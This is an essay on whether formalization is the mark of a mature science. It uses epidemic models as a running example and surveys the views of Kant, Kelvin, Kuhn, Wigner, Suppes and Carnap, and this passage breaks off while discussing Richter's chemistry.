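# Whether formalization is the mark of a mature science

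## What formalization and maturity mean

Formalization means restating a theory in mathematics or logic, so that people can derive its consequences by explicit rules instead of their own judgment. Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether a field needs it to count as a mature science. Immanuel Kant held in 1786 that a study of nature is "proper science" only so far as it contains mathematics. He used the term for a system of knowledge that explains from underlying principles and is certain independently of experience. Many physicists have thought something similar. Their opponents point to theories in biology, history and medicine that seem complete without equations. The dispute also has practical importance for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, where much of the thinking still relies on informal concepts.

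"Formalization" and "maturity" each have several meanings. People call a field formal because its researchers count things, write equations, or prove theorems. They call a science mature because its predictions come true, or merely because its researchers have stopped quarrelling. Two people can argue about whether maturity requires formalization without noticing that they mean different things.

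### Five levels of formality

This report distinguishes five levels of formalization, from least to most formal. People state an informal theory in words or diagrams and draw its consequences by judgment. Quantification is measuring or counting the things a theory describes. A mathematical model is a set of equations or a program that represents some features of a system and leaves out others. Axiomatization is stating all of a theory's assumptions, so that one can derive every result from them. At the last level, a computer has checked the theory's proofs. The study of why epidemics end has passed through all five levels, which makes it a convenient example.

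In the 1920s, people commonly thought that an epidemic ended because nobody susceptible was left or because the germ had lost its virulence. *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) argued that neither conclusion follows from the mere fact that an epidemic has stopped. According to *Modeling-informed policy, policy evaluated by modeling* (2022), Kermack and McKendrick's approach was new because they asked about the whole course of an epidemic and not only about how infection spreads. Their answer can be stated without mathematics. An epidemic fades when each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. As people recover and become immune, more of a sick person's contacts cannot catch the disease, and at some point the average drops below one.

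That is already a real theory. It names a cause, needs no training to follow, and assumes little beyond contagion and lasting immunity. But nobody can use it to work out how many people will fall ill. Words also drift in meaning. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, found authors using "herd immunity" for the proportion of people who are immune, for a threshold that this proportion must pass, and for a pattern of immunity that keeps a new infection out. Sorting out these meanings doesn't require equations. Some alignment researchers call this kind of work deconfusion, meaning research that aims to make it possible to think about a topic without repeatedly talking nonsense.

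Kermack and McKendrick quantified an epidemic using weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 17, 1905 to July 21, 1906. Deaths rose to about 900 a week and then fell. Counting adds a pattern that any explanation has to reproduce. It also adds an assumption, in this case that deaths can stand in for the number of cases coming to an end, which was reasonable because at least 80 to 90 percent of reported cases were fatal. But the counts can't show which explanation is right, because deaths would rise and fall whether the disease was running out of people to infect, the germ was weakening, or the average number of people infected by each case had dropped below one.

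The model is where the theory acquires consequences that nobody could have read off the words. Let S, I and R be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered. Let b be the rate at which contact spreads the disease, and g the rate at which infectious people recover, so that 1/g is the average length of an infection. Then:

dS/dt = −bSI

dI/dt = bSI − gI

dR/dt = gI

The middle equation factors into dI/dt = I(bS − g). As long as anyone is infectious, infections grow when bS is larger than g and shrink when it is smaller, so the turning point is S = g/b. The ratio b/g is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many people a typical case infects when everybody else is susceptible. Infections therefore fall once S is below 1/R0. If R0 is 3, they fall once fewer than a third of people are susceptible, so more than two thirds must be immune.

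Other results follow with little extra work. If a vaccine cuts transmission only by a fraction E, the share of people who need it rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E, as Fine and colleagues set out. With R0 at 3, a vaccine that is 80 percent effective requires 83 percent coverage, and one that is 60 percent effective cannot eliminate the disease even if everybody takes it. An epidemic that reaches the threshold begins to shrink, but it continues for a while because many sick people are still infecting others. Kermack and McKendrick derived an equation for the final toll. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, it comes to −ln(1 − p) = R0 × p, where p is the share of people who ever catch the disease. For R0 = 3, p is about 94 percent, so an epidemic left to itself infects nearly everyone, even though immunity in two thirds of the population would have prevented it. It is hard to see how anyone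 could get those two numbers from the sentence about infecting fewer than one other person.

Formalizing the verbal theory adds assumptions. *Compartmental Epidemiological Models* (Barz, Furlanetto and Sasse, 2026) lists six, almost none of which the verbal theory requires. Everyone belongs to exactly one compartment. People within a compartment are interchangeable. The flows between compartments depend only on the totals. The process has no memory, so someone ten days into the illness is exactly as likely to recover tomorrow as someone who caught it this morning. Chance fluctuations average out. Nobody is born, moves away or dies of another cause.

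*Modeling complex systems* (2021) puts uniform mixing among the assumptions with the largest effects on an epidemic's overall course. Fine and colleagues give an example. Suppose each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people, while each low-risk case infects one low-risk person. R0 is then 5, and the formula calls for vaccinating 80 percent of everybody, when vaccinating 80 percent of the high-risk group alone would be enough. To fit the Bombay deaths, Kermack and McKendrick had to treat human plague as a reflection of plague in rats, with every rat equally susceptible and equally exposed. They wrote that none of their assumptions strictly held and warned against reading the disease's actual rates off the curve. Fine and colleagues call models "just tautologies of their assumptions". That is a little unfair to a derivation with a surprising result, but evidence for the assumptions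 does have to come from outside the model.

A theory can be written in equations without all its assumptions being stated. According to the philosopher Suppes (1992), in *Axiomatic Methods in Science*, to axiomatize a theory is to define a predicate in set theory. For epidemics, that means saying exactly which mathematical objects count as an SIR epidemic: three differentiable functions of time and two positive constants that obey the equations above, with the three shares adding up to one and none of them negative at the start. Whether a claim follows from the definition is then a precise question. *Notes on the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1971) lists the mathematical assumptions of the 1927 model and re-examines its best-known theorem, that an epidemic develops if and only if the population density exceeds a critical value. The theorem turned out to be false as stated, and the paper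 proves a weaker one.

Axiomatization assumes a good deal of mathematics, including the real numbers and calculus. It also requires a choice of starting point. One can take an epidemic model's equations as axioms or derive them from assumptions about individuals. Equations derived this way hold only in the limit of an extremely large population, as *Modelling Epidemics on Networks* (2011) explains, so they are only approximate for a village of two hundred people.

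*Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (Hulak, Ramos and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, if I is above zero, infections rise exactly when bS/g is greater than 1. It uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. On paper the proof is one line of algebra, but the Isabelle development runs to about 2,000 lines. Most of the work went into proving facts that textbooks leave in the background, such as that no share ever becomes negative and that the equations have a solution for all future time. The solution cannot run off to infinity because it stays within bounds, but saying that it always stays within bounds presupposes that it always exists. Hulak and colleagues avoided this circularity by proving the bounds only for stretches of time on which they already had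 a solution, and then extending those stretches.

Readers must still trust Isabelle, its libraries, and their own understanding of what the formal statement means. Theorem names can mislead them, since "initial_no_epidemic" proves only that infections do not rise at the outset, and "peak_iff" does not prove that a peak ever occurs. Isabelle does not check names or physical units, and a proof of this sort gives no evidence about whether measles follows the equations. In general, moving from a model to axioms to a checked proof makes it harder to be mistaken about what follows from the assumptions, but it adds no observations.

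### What can make a science mature

The best-known account of scientific maturity comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) tied maturity to the arrival of a paradigm, an achievement striking enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. He based his picture of the time before a paradigm largely on the study of electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and friction to be basic and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Then Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, and most of the field adopted his theory,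 although he never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Researchers stopped arguing over foundations in every book and took up narrower and more exacting problems.

This criterion does not require mathematics. Kuhn's examples of works that once defined a field in this way include Newton's *Principia* and Ptolemy's *Almagest*, which are thoroughly mathematical, but also Franklin's book on electricity and Charles Lyell's on geology, which argue mostly in prose. If maturity requires only a shared paradigm, a science can be mature without being formalized.

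People also use "maturity" in other senses, and a field can be mature in one sense but not another. One sense is that results accumulate. They do under a paradigm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes how a scientific revolution can leave a field without an explanation it used to have. Kuhn thought a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems but may lose some of its qualitative explanations, which is at least a small point in favor of quantitative results.

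Predictive success is a separate matter. Booß-Bavnbek (2009), in *The Mathematization of the Individual Sciences*, recounts that until the middle of the seventeenth century astrologers and navigators trusted planetary tables built on Ptolemy's earth-centered system more than Kepler's. By this account, a false but heavily mathematical theory served its users well. Agreement among experts is not strictly required for maturity, and it is not entirely reassuring evidence of it. Electricians after Franklin still disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two, but they decided that no experiment could settle the question and kept working. Some agreement also comes about because, as Kuhn observed, a profession ignores the people who hold out.

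A mature science can be defined as a field with shared standards, accumulating results, and reliable predictions or explanations. Including explanations leaves the main question open. If the definition required predictions to three decimal places, it would require mathematics, and "mature sciences are mathematical" would be true by definition and not worth investigating.

### Four claims about formalization

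Someone who calls formalization the mark of a mature science might mean that it is necessary for maturity, sufficient for it, usually found alongside it, or just useful at any stage. Quite different evidence is relevant to each claim.

A single mature field that relies on verbal theory would refute the claim that a science must be formalized to be mature. Defenders of the claim also need to say which level of formalization they mean. Computer-checked proof can't be a requirement, since physics was mature long before computers existed. Full axiomatization is not a plausible requirement either, because working scientists rarely attempt it. The claim is worth debating mainly when formalization means using mathematical models.

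Formalization alone does not seem to make a science mature, because published equations do not organize a field if few people in it use them. Epidemiologists had a good model from 1927 onward, but according to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*, it was neglected for decades until Roy Anderson and Robert May brought it back to prominence in 1979.

A single case cannot show whether formalization usually accompanies maturity. That requires a base rate, here the share of informal theories that somebody later formalized. Even a high share would not show which causes the other. Mathematics may bring about agreement, or mathematicians may tend to enter a field once it has settled enough to be worth their time.

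The claim about usefulness is the most modest, and one can accept it while rejecting all the others. One can test it by comparing work done with and without mathematics. The threshold 1 − 1/R0 is a fair example of what mathematics can add. It is what Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one that is similar enough and more fruitful. The threshold helps explain why epidemics end, but it can be a poor guide to how much vaccine to order. Fine and colleagues warn managers of vaccination programs to be wary of such thresholds because they greatly simplify real populations, and say that in most circumstances the sensible course is to aim for 100 percent coverage.

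Much of the confusion in this debate comes from inferring one claim from another that doesn't support it. Some people show that models helped in one field and conclude that fields without models are not sciences. Others show that a field did well with verbal theories and conclude that mathematics would have added nothing to it.

### Final informal theories

The claim that formalization is necessary for maturity depends mainly on whether there are any final informal theories. These are informal theories that are well confirmed, still provide the explanations in their field, and have not been replaced by formal versions. Candidates are easier to name than to defend, because a theory can fail to qualify in several ways.

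A theory stated in words may be popular without being well confirmed, as the two old explanations of why epidemics end were. Or it may be a translation of a mathematical theory. Physics textbooks teach that light is photons, but, as Kuhn pointed out, this wording derives from a more elaborate mathematical characterization, and research proceeds from the mathematics. Similarly, the statement that an epidemic ends when each case infects fewer than one other person is a good summary, but epidemiologists use the mathematics to work out how many people must be immune.

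A practical test of whether a theory is formal is what specialists do when they disagree about its consequences. If they compute, the theory is formal, even if they often explain it in prose. If they go back to the cases, specimens or documents and argue, it is informal, even if the evidence includes many measurements, because quantification alone does not replace a verbal theory. Neither does a model that hardly anyone uses, and a model of part of a theory replaces only that part.

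Calling a theory final is partly a prediction, so its age matters. A ten-year-old theory with no formal version may lack one only because nobody has written it yet. A theory that has lasted a century and outlasted serious attempts to put it into equations has a much better claim to being final, though it could still lose that status at any time.

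## The philosophical case for mathematical science

The best-known argument that a science must be mathematical is Kant's, in the preface to the *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786). Kant argued from what scientific knowledge ought to be, while later defenders of mathematics mostly argued from the success of physics or the usefulness of exact statements in disputes. Someone can reject Kant's argument and still accept one of the others.

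### How Kant got from certainty to mathematics

Van den Berg (2009), in *Kant's conception of proper science*, finds three requirements in Kant's preface. A proper science must be a system, explain things from their grounds, and be certain in the strong sense that people know its laws could not have been otherwise.

Kant used "explaining from grounds" to mean showing why something is true, not just giving good evidence that it is. Astronomers learned that light takes time to travel by timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. The eclipses are a reason to believe that light has a finite speed, but they don't cause it to have one. In an early work, Kant contrasted them with Descartes's hypothesis that light consists of a series of impacts among elastic globules. The hypothesis was wrong, but it was the right kind of explanation because it proposed a cause. Classification doesn't explain from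 grounds either. Linnaeus's system places lions among the felines without explaining why they are built that way.

Kant uses these requirements to rank studies of nature, as Williams explains in *Kant on the Special Sciences*. A study that only puts facts in order, such as Linnaeus's botany, is a "historical doctrine of nature". A study that also contains causal laws established by experiment is a science "improperly" so called. Only a study whose basic laws are certain is a proper science, and Kant thought physics was the only one.

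The argument for mathematics starts from certainty. Experience can show that every stone anyone has dropped has fallen, but not that stones must fall. If a proper science consists of laws that must hold, then people have to know its basic principles a priori (independently of experience). Kant thought that philosophy could supply a few very general principles of this sort without mathematics, such as that every event has a cause. But this principle applies equally to everything that happens, and a physicist wants to know about bodies in particular.

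Kant argued that to know something about a specific kind of natural thing without observing it, one would have to know it from its mere possibility. Analyzing the concept of a body shows only that one can think about bodies without contradiction, not that a body could exist in nature. Showing that also requires what Kant called an intuition, a representation of a single particular thing, which has to come from somewhere other than experience. He called producing such an intuition constructing a concept.

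The easiest examples come from geometry. Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Measuring wooden triangles would establish this only for the triangles measured, and Kant did not think it followed from the definition of a triangle either. He thought we see that it is true by drawing a triangle, on paper or in the imagination. We draw a particular triangle, but the reasoning does not depend on its size or proportions, so the result holds for all triangles.

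Kant defined mathematics as knowledge gained by constructing concepts. He concluded that any study of a specific part of nature contains "only as much proper science as there is mathematics therein".

Kant wanted science to be mathematical in the sense that people could derive its laws from its basic concepts, in the way they derive theorems about triangles. Van den Berg argues convincingly that this was not a demand for measurement, although people often read it that way. Measuring something requires choosing a unit, such as the length of a particular rod, and mathematics does not supply that unit. Kant also knew, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that chemists had already measured the ratios in which substances react. He still refused to call chemistry a proper science, so quantification was not enough for him.

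Kant's main illustration was the law that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Newton proved that if a body moves along an ellipse, and the line from it to one focus sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then the force on it points toward that focus and falls off as the square of the distance. Astronomers observe that planets move this way, so the force that holds them in orbit obeys an inverse-square law.

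A circular orbit makes the reasoning easier to follow. A body moving at speed v around a circle of radius r accelerates toward the center at a rate of v²/r. If one orbit takes a time T, then v = 2πr/T, and the acceleration is 4π²r/T². Kepler had found that, for the planets, T² is proportional to r³. Putting r³ in place of T² makes the acceleration proportional to r/r³, which is 1/r². A planet four times as far from the sun as another therefore has one sixteenth the acceleration. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept this conclusion, without needing to examine each planet separately.

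Even here, according to van den Berg, the mathematics does not explain why the planets accelerate as they do. Gravity explains that, and the proof only gives people a reason to believe in the inverse-square law. Mathematics meets Kant's requirement of certainty but not his requirement of explanation, so a field could in principle meet either requirement without the other.

### Chemistry, psychology and living things

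Kant thought chemistry was not a proper science because nobody had a concept of chemical action that could be constructed a priori. A proper chemistry would need a law for how the parts of matter approach and withdraw from each other, so that one could work out their motions in space. He wrote that this demand would be met "only with great difficulty", if ever. In the meantime, he called chemistry a "systematic art".

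Kant was less dismissive of chemistry than this suggests. Some of Newton's followers had tried to explain chemical combination by attraction between particles. But chemical attraction is selective and, unlike gravity, is not proportional to the quantity of matter, so they proposed short-range forces that depended on the shapes and textures of particles, which nobody could observe. The chemist Georg Stahl instead assumed a substance, phlogiston, that supposedly made things flammable. He heated metals until they turned to powder, which he thought drove the phlogiston out. He then recovered the metal by heating the powder with charcoal, which he thought put the phlogiston back. As Williams shows, Kant admired these experiments and sided with Stahl's approach. He therefore preferred a chemistry without mathematical laws to one that aimed at them, because chemists could test the former. Phlogiston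 turned out not to exist, but whether Kant was right to prefer a theory chemists could work with is a separate question.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant thought chemistry could ever become part of physics. Kant believed that when one substance dissolves in another, each completely penetrates the other, so that even the smallest part of the solution contains both. Williams reports that Michael Bennett McNulty thinks this view rules out reducing chemistry to the laws of motion, while Michael Friedman thinks Kant left the question open.

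Kant ranked psychology below chemistry because he thought it could never be more than a historical doctrine. One of his reasons was that mathematics could add little to the study of thoughts and feelings, which occur in time but not in space, and time has only one dimension. Mathematics could at least establish that mental changes are continuous, but Kant compared this contribution to what the study of the straight line adds to geometry as a whole.

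Kant's other reasons concerned experiments. Nobody can separate two feelings and recombine them, as a chemist can with two substances. Other people do not submit to such experiments at our convenience, and observing a state of mind changes it. These objections would apply even if science required no mathematics, so the verdict on psychology does not depend on the argument about constructing concepts. Some interpreters think Kant was criticizing only the introspective psychology of Christian Wolff and Alexander Baumgarten. Williams doubts this, since Kant raised similar worries about the study of human behavior from the outside.

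Living things posed another problem. Kant pointed to a bird's hollow bones and the placement of its wings and tail. Each part suits the others, yet under the laws of matter the same material could have come together in a thousand other ways. The parts of a watch fit together too, but a watchmaker put them there, whereas a tree grows its own parts, keeps itself alive and produces other trees. Kant concluded that people can make sense of an organism only by thinking of its parts as serving purposes.

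Kant went on to say in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that it is absurd to hope for "another Newton" who would explain how natural laws that no intention has ordered produce even a blade of grass. In the next few lines, which people who quote this usually leave out, he added that it would be presumptuous to claim that nature contains no hidden mechanism sufficient to produce organisms. His claim was about what human beings can understand, and he left open what actually produces the grass.

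In the blade of grass passage, Kant doubted whether mechanical laws can explain organization. He did not discuss certainty or the construction of concepts there, and a verbal theory could remove his doubt if it explained well enough how parts come to suit each other. The passage is therefore an example of a demand for explanation, although it is often treated as an example of his demand for mathematics.

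### What survives without certainty

The weakest step in Kant's argument is the claim that proper science must be certain a priori. Physics itself does not meet this standard, since the argument about gravity relies on Kepler's law, which comes from observation. Van den Berg acknowledges this, but holds that the inverse-square law still counts as certain for Kant because the proof depends on a priori principles. That seems too generous. A conclusion can be no more certain than its premises, so we can be certain only that if the planets move as Kepler described, the force obeys an inverse-square law.

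The planets do not move exactly as Newton's theory predicts. Mercury's orbit rotates slowly around the sun, slightly faster than the theory allows. Einstein accounted for the difference in 1915 with a theory of gravity in which the inverse-square law is only an approximation. In that theory the angles of a large triangle in space need not add up to 180 degrees, so constructing a figure in the imagination is not a safe guide to physical space. No science, then, has met Kant's standard for a proper science.

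Replacing "certain" with "well confirmed" does not save the argument, because the rest of it depends on certainty. Kant needed a priori principles because experience cannot show that a law must hold, and he needed mathematics because only constructed concepts could supply such principles for specific kinds of things. If a law only has to be confirmed by experience, his reasons for requiring a priori principles and mathematics no longer apply.

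Kant's requirements of system and explanation are still good ones. Neither calls for mathematics, and Kant thought that chemistry met both without it. Williams argues that Kant never limited genuine science to what he called proper science. In his 1785 physics lectures, Kant told students that only the smallest part of natural events can be demonstrated mathematically. Mathematical principles explain why snow falls, but the empirical laws of chemistry explain how drops form from vapor.

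A weaker version of the claim is also defensible, namely that scientists have a strong reason to use mathematics where its concepts fit. When they can describe something in terms of magnitudes such as distance and time, they can work out exactly what will happen in cases nobody has examined, as Newton did for the planets. This doesn't show that every subject can be described in such terms, or that a subject that can't be is immature.

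### Measurement and the record of physics

In an 1883 lecture on electrical units, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said that if you cannot express what you are speaking about in numbers, your knowledge is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". He allowed that it may be the beginning of knowledge, but thought it hardly amounts to science.

Kelvin's demand for quantification made sense for electrical engineers, who cannot compare two telegraph cables without agreeing on units of resistance. It is much less convincing as a general standard for science. Kelvin was asking for less than Kant had demanded, and counts alone often cannot show which of several theories is right, as with the plague deaths in Bombay. Quantification did not always keep Kelvin from error either, since his calculation of the age of the Earth came out far too low.

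Kuhn replied to this view in *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science* (1961), which opens with the version of Kelvin's dictum on the facade of a social science building at the University of Chicago. Kuhn thought that science textbooks misled people by printing predicted and measured values side by side, as though scientists collect numbers and then find the laws in them. He argued that this rarely happened in the history of physics and chemistry. Scientists usually had to know what regularity they were looking for before they could design instruments to find it or judge what would count as agreement.

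John Dalton's atomic theory implied that when two elements form more than one compound, the amounts of one that combine with a fixed amount of the other should be in ratios of small whole numbers. Chemists had been analyzing compounds carefully for years without noticing this pattern. Kuhn reported that Joseph Proust's measurements for the two oxides of copper gave an oxygen ratio of 1.47 to 1, where Dalton's theory required 2 to 1. Even perfect measurements might not have revealed the pattern. One oxide is about 11 percent oxygen by weight and the other about 20 percent, and the ratio of two appears only when one divides the weight of the oxygen by the weight of the copper. Dalton's theory gave chemists a reason to do that.

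Kuhn considered thorough quantification a worthy goal for any science, and he thought an exact discrepancy between theory and observation, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, was especially hard to explain away. But he denied that a field could reach that goal just by measuring more. If Kuhn is right, useful measurement is more often a result of having a good theory than a way to get one, and the theory can be largely qualitative at first. His evidence is a set of historical cases that he selected, nearly all from the physical sciences, although those are the fields where Kelvin's view ought to hold best.

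The physicist Eugene Wigner gave a stronger argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), where he observed that mathematical laws often turn out to be far more accurate than the evidence that suggested them. Newton could verify his law of gravity to within about 4 percent, Wigner wrote, but it later proved accurate to within a ten-thousandth of a percent. Physicists devised the rules of quantum mechanics for a narrow set of problems, then applied them to the helium atom, where the older rules they were based on made no sense. The calculations agreed with experiment to within one part in ten million. No verbal theory has a record like this, and it is hard to believe that physics could have achieved anything similar without mathematics.

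Wigner's examples have less clear implications for other subjects. He pointed out that physicists succeed partly by looking for exact laws while taking as given the particular arrangement of things the laws apply to. Newton's laws describe how the planets will move once you know where they are, but don't explain why there are eight of them. The same method may accomplish much less in a field whose main questions are about particular arrangements. Physicists have also had considerable freedom to choose which regularities to study, and they naturally made the most progress on those their mathematics could handle. Wigner also warned that some theories physicists know to be false, including Ptolemy's epicycles and Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, gave remarkably accurate results.

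### Suppes's six reasons

*The Desirability of Formalization in Science* (Suppes, 1968) makes the most thorough modern case for formalization. Suppes argued that exact statement helps people understand their own theories and settle their disagreements, a case that depends neither on certainty nor on the successes of physics. By formalization he meant stating a theory within set theory, which amounts to axiomatizing it and is more demanding than using equations.

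Suppes gave six reasons, and the first was explicitness. His example was the work of Andrei Kolmogorov, who axiomatized probability in 1933. Before then, Suppes wrote, people were confused about elementary matters, such as what sort of thing has a probability. Kolmogorov began with a set of possible outcomes and assigned probabilities to collections of outcomes, which he called events. No event has a probability below zero, and the event that includes every outcome has a probability of one. If several events cannot occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities, even when there are infinitely many of them. Much of the theory follows from these rules. For example, an event and its opposite cannot occur together and between them cover every outcome, so if the probability of rain is 0.3, the probability of no rain must be 0.7.

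Mathematicians accepted Kolmogorov's axioms almost at once, but, as Suppes acknowledged, this did not end the debate about what probability is. Some things that nobody would call probabilities also satisfy the axioms. If you cut up a cake, for example, each part's share of the total weight satisfies them all. The axioms let people argue about the meaning of probability without also having to argue about how to calculate with it.

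Suppes's second reason was standardization. If every science stated its theories in the same mathematical language, people could move between fields more easily. He thought systematic evidence would show that students who know set theory learn new sciences faster, but he did not present any. His third reason, generality, was that formalization removes accidental features of the way people first thought of a theory. In the 1920s physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics. One described continuous waves, and the other used matrices, which are square arrays of numbers. The two looked quite different, and physicists argued about which to use. Mathematicians then showed that both are realizations of a single structure called a Hilbert space, a kind of geometry with infinitely many dimensions. Any calculation in one version has a counterpart in the other, so the choice between them became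 largely a matter of convenience. The proof did not settle what happens to an electron between measurements, and physicists still disagree about that.

The fourth reason, objectivity, is similar. Some psychologists explained learning by links between stimuli and responses, and others by people's choice of strategies. For many of the best-studied experiments, Suppes wrote, one can prove that exact versions of the two theories have the same structure, so psychologists who thought they disagreed about those experiments were only using different words.

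The two remaining reasons concern assumptions. A formalized theory is self-contained, because formalizing it means stating everything it relies on at the start. Suppes complained that physicists throw out unwanted solutions to their equations on "physical grounds" that they never listed among their assumptions. He compared this to changing the foundation of a house while building the upper floors. Formalization also lets people look for the minimal assumptions a theory needs. Suppes thought a good test of how well people understand a theory was whether they could take the search for its minimal assumptions seriously. They can for a branch of classical physics, but not for psychoanalysis.

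Suppes's main example of minimal assumptions was special relativity. The theory's central result is the Lorentz transformation, which relates one observer's measurements of time and distance to those of another observer moving at a constant speed relative to the first. Textbooks usually derive it from several assumptions, some of them vague. Suppes had proved that one is enough. It concerns any two events on the path of something moving freely, separated by a time t and a distance d. The observers disagree about t and d, but they are assumed to agree on c²t² − d², where c is the speed of light. The Lorentz transformation follows from this assumption, and so does the observers' constant relative speed, which therefore doesn't have to be assumed separately.

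Suppes's best argument may be one he left off his list. He thought that people who claim something is impossible especially need formal proof. The physicist Norman Campbell had claimed that nobody can measure temperature fundamentally, that is, without relying on earlier measurements of something else, because temperatures do not add. Two liters of gas at 20 degrees do not combine to make a gas at 40 degrees. That is true, but Suppes replied that a scale does not require addition. Being able to judge when two differences are equal is enough. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 20 and 30. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, and the differences are again equal. The conversion does not preserve sums, since 10 plus 20 is 30 but 50 plus 68 is not 86. A scale based on equal differences is coherent, and it can be set up from qualitative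 judgments alone. Campbell's view had spread into psychology, where it misled people for decades about what they could measure. If he had tried to prove it, he would probably have noticed that he had not shown that measurement requires addition.

Suppes found the same fault in a dispute over language. Some linguists argued that people could not learn language through conditioning, because no machine with a fixed amount of memory can produce every string of letters that reads the same in both directions. The claim about machines is correct, but Suppes objected that the linguists never showed what such strings have to do with how people actually speak. The missing step was about people, so a better proof about machines would not have supplied it.

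Suppes ended with the much stronger claim that formalization is necessary because there is "no other general means" of resolving conceptual conflict in science. His own paper contains good evidence against this. He admitted in 1968 that none of the twentieth century's historically important papers on relativity or quantum mechanics had a clearly formalized mathematical style. Even John von Neumann's famous book of 1932 axiomatized Hilbert space but not quantum mechanics. Suppes also complained that the physicist Alfred Robb had published adequate axioms for relativity more than thirty years earlier and that hardly any other physicists knew about them, which he found ironic. But this also means that physicists came to agree about relativity, and used it with great success, without the axioms. Biologists likewise mostly did without the axioms that Joseph Woodger wrote for them in the 1930s.

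Physicists did use a great deal of mathematics, so Suppes's admission counts only against the view that a mature science needs axioms. It leaves open whether a mature science needs mathematical models. He tried to support the broader view with history. Archimedes, Ptolemy and Newton all wrote in the style of geometry, the most formal style available to them. But he restricted this claim to "quantitative science", and it is not very surprising that the quantitative sciences of antiquity were mathematical. The restriction leaves out Aristotle's studies of animals and all of Greek medicine.

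### Whether the exact concept is still the same concept

All of Suppes's reasons assume that a formal theory is about the same thing as the informal theory it replaces. Carnap addressed this in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he set out four criteria for a good explication. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, similarity keeps the new concept relevant, and the other three criteria ensure that it is an improvement.

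Carnap's example was the word "fish". People once used it for more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. The new concept could have been closer to the old one, but it is much more fruitful, because more general statements are true of the animals it covers. It is also more exact, although it contains no mathematics. Scientists can therefore gain at least some of the benefits Suppes described even if they don't formalize anything in his sense.

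Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that fruitfulness is the most important of the four criteria, and that exactness matters mainly because it tends to be fruitful. They also point out that exactness is a matter of degree. In their example, the debates in Plato's Academy led Aristotle to write down rules for a game of questions and answers. Those rules led to a definition of a deductive argument, and the definition led to his formal system of syllogisms. Each stage was exact enough to build on, though the early ones were entirely verbal.

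The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication can change the subject. If somebody is puzzled by an everyday concept, defining a more exact scientific concept may be irrelevant to the puzzle. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred purposes but worse than a specialized tool for any one of them. According to De Benedetto (2023), Carnap's reply makes clear that a concept is exact only relative to some task, so the same concept can be exact enough for one purpose and too vague for another.

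This is a good answer when people know what the task is. Zoologists wanted to make general statements about animals, and nobody lost anything when they stopped classifying whales as fish. Strawson's objection has more force when the original question still matters. If psychologists define intelligence as a score on a test, they can study the scores precisely, but people who wanted to know what intelligence is may reasonably feel that their question hasn't been answered.

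Dutilh Novaes and Reck see a deeper problem, which they call the paradox of adequate formalization. In Carnap's terms, similarity and fruitfulness conflict. We seem to learn nothing new from a formal version that matches the informal concept at every point. An informative version must differ from the concept somewhere, and then we can ask whether it is still about the same thing. They conclude that formalization is paradoxical by nature but still worth doing because it helps people discover things.

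The word "paradox" may be a little strong. People can believe every assumption of a formal theory and still be surprised by its results, because they do not foresee everything that follows from their beliefs. The final toll of an epidemic in Kermack and McKendrick's model is one such surprise. But someone has to decide whether to accept a surprising result or conclude that the formal version is wrong, and the formal theory cannot settle this.

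Kolmogorov's axioms of probability rule out a lottery that picks one whole number, with every whole number equally likely, though many people find the idea perfectly intelligible. The probabilities of all the numbers have to add up to one. If each number has a probability of zero, they add up to zero, and if each has the same probability above zero, however small, they add up to infinity. The conflict arises because the axioms apply the addition rule to infinitely many events. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected that part of the rule, partly because of lotteries like this one. Kolmogorov had defended it mainly as useful in research, and most mathematicians have kept it because so many theorems depend on it. The two sides agree about what follows from the rule but not about whether it belongs in the concept of probability, so they have had to argue that question in words.

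## Kant's forecasts tested on chemistry and psychology

Kant doubted that chemistry would become a proper science and thought that psychology never could. Later readers can check both forecasts against events.

### Richter's tables

Three years after Kant published his verdict, Jeremias Benjamin Richter submitted a dissertation on the use of mathematics in chemistry. Richter had left the engineering corps of the Prussian army to study at Königsberg, where Kant taught. Schummer (2012), in *Why Mathematical Chemistry Cannot Copy Mathematical Physics*, calls him "Kant's own student" and holds that he disproved his professor, but Snelders, in *Richter, Jeremias Benjamin*, says only that Richter "probably attended" Kant's lectures. Richter accepted Kant's premise that all true science is applied mathematics but rejected his conclusion about chemistry.

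Richter noticed that when he mixed neutral solutions of calcium acetate and potassium tartrate, the two salts exchanged partners but the mixture stayed neutral. He reasoned that acids and bases must combine in fixed proportions that carry over from one salt to another. If certain amounts of two bases neutralize the same amount of one acid, they will also neutralize equal amounts of any other acid.

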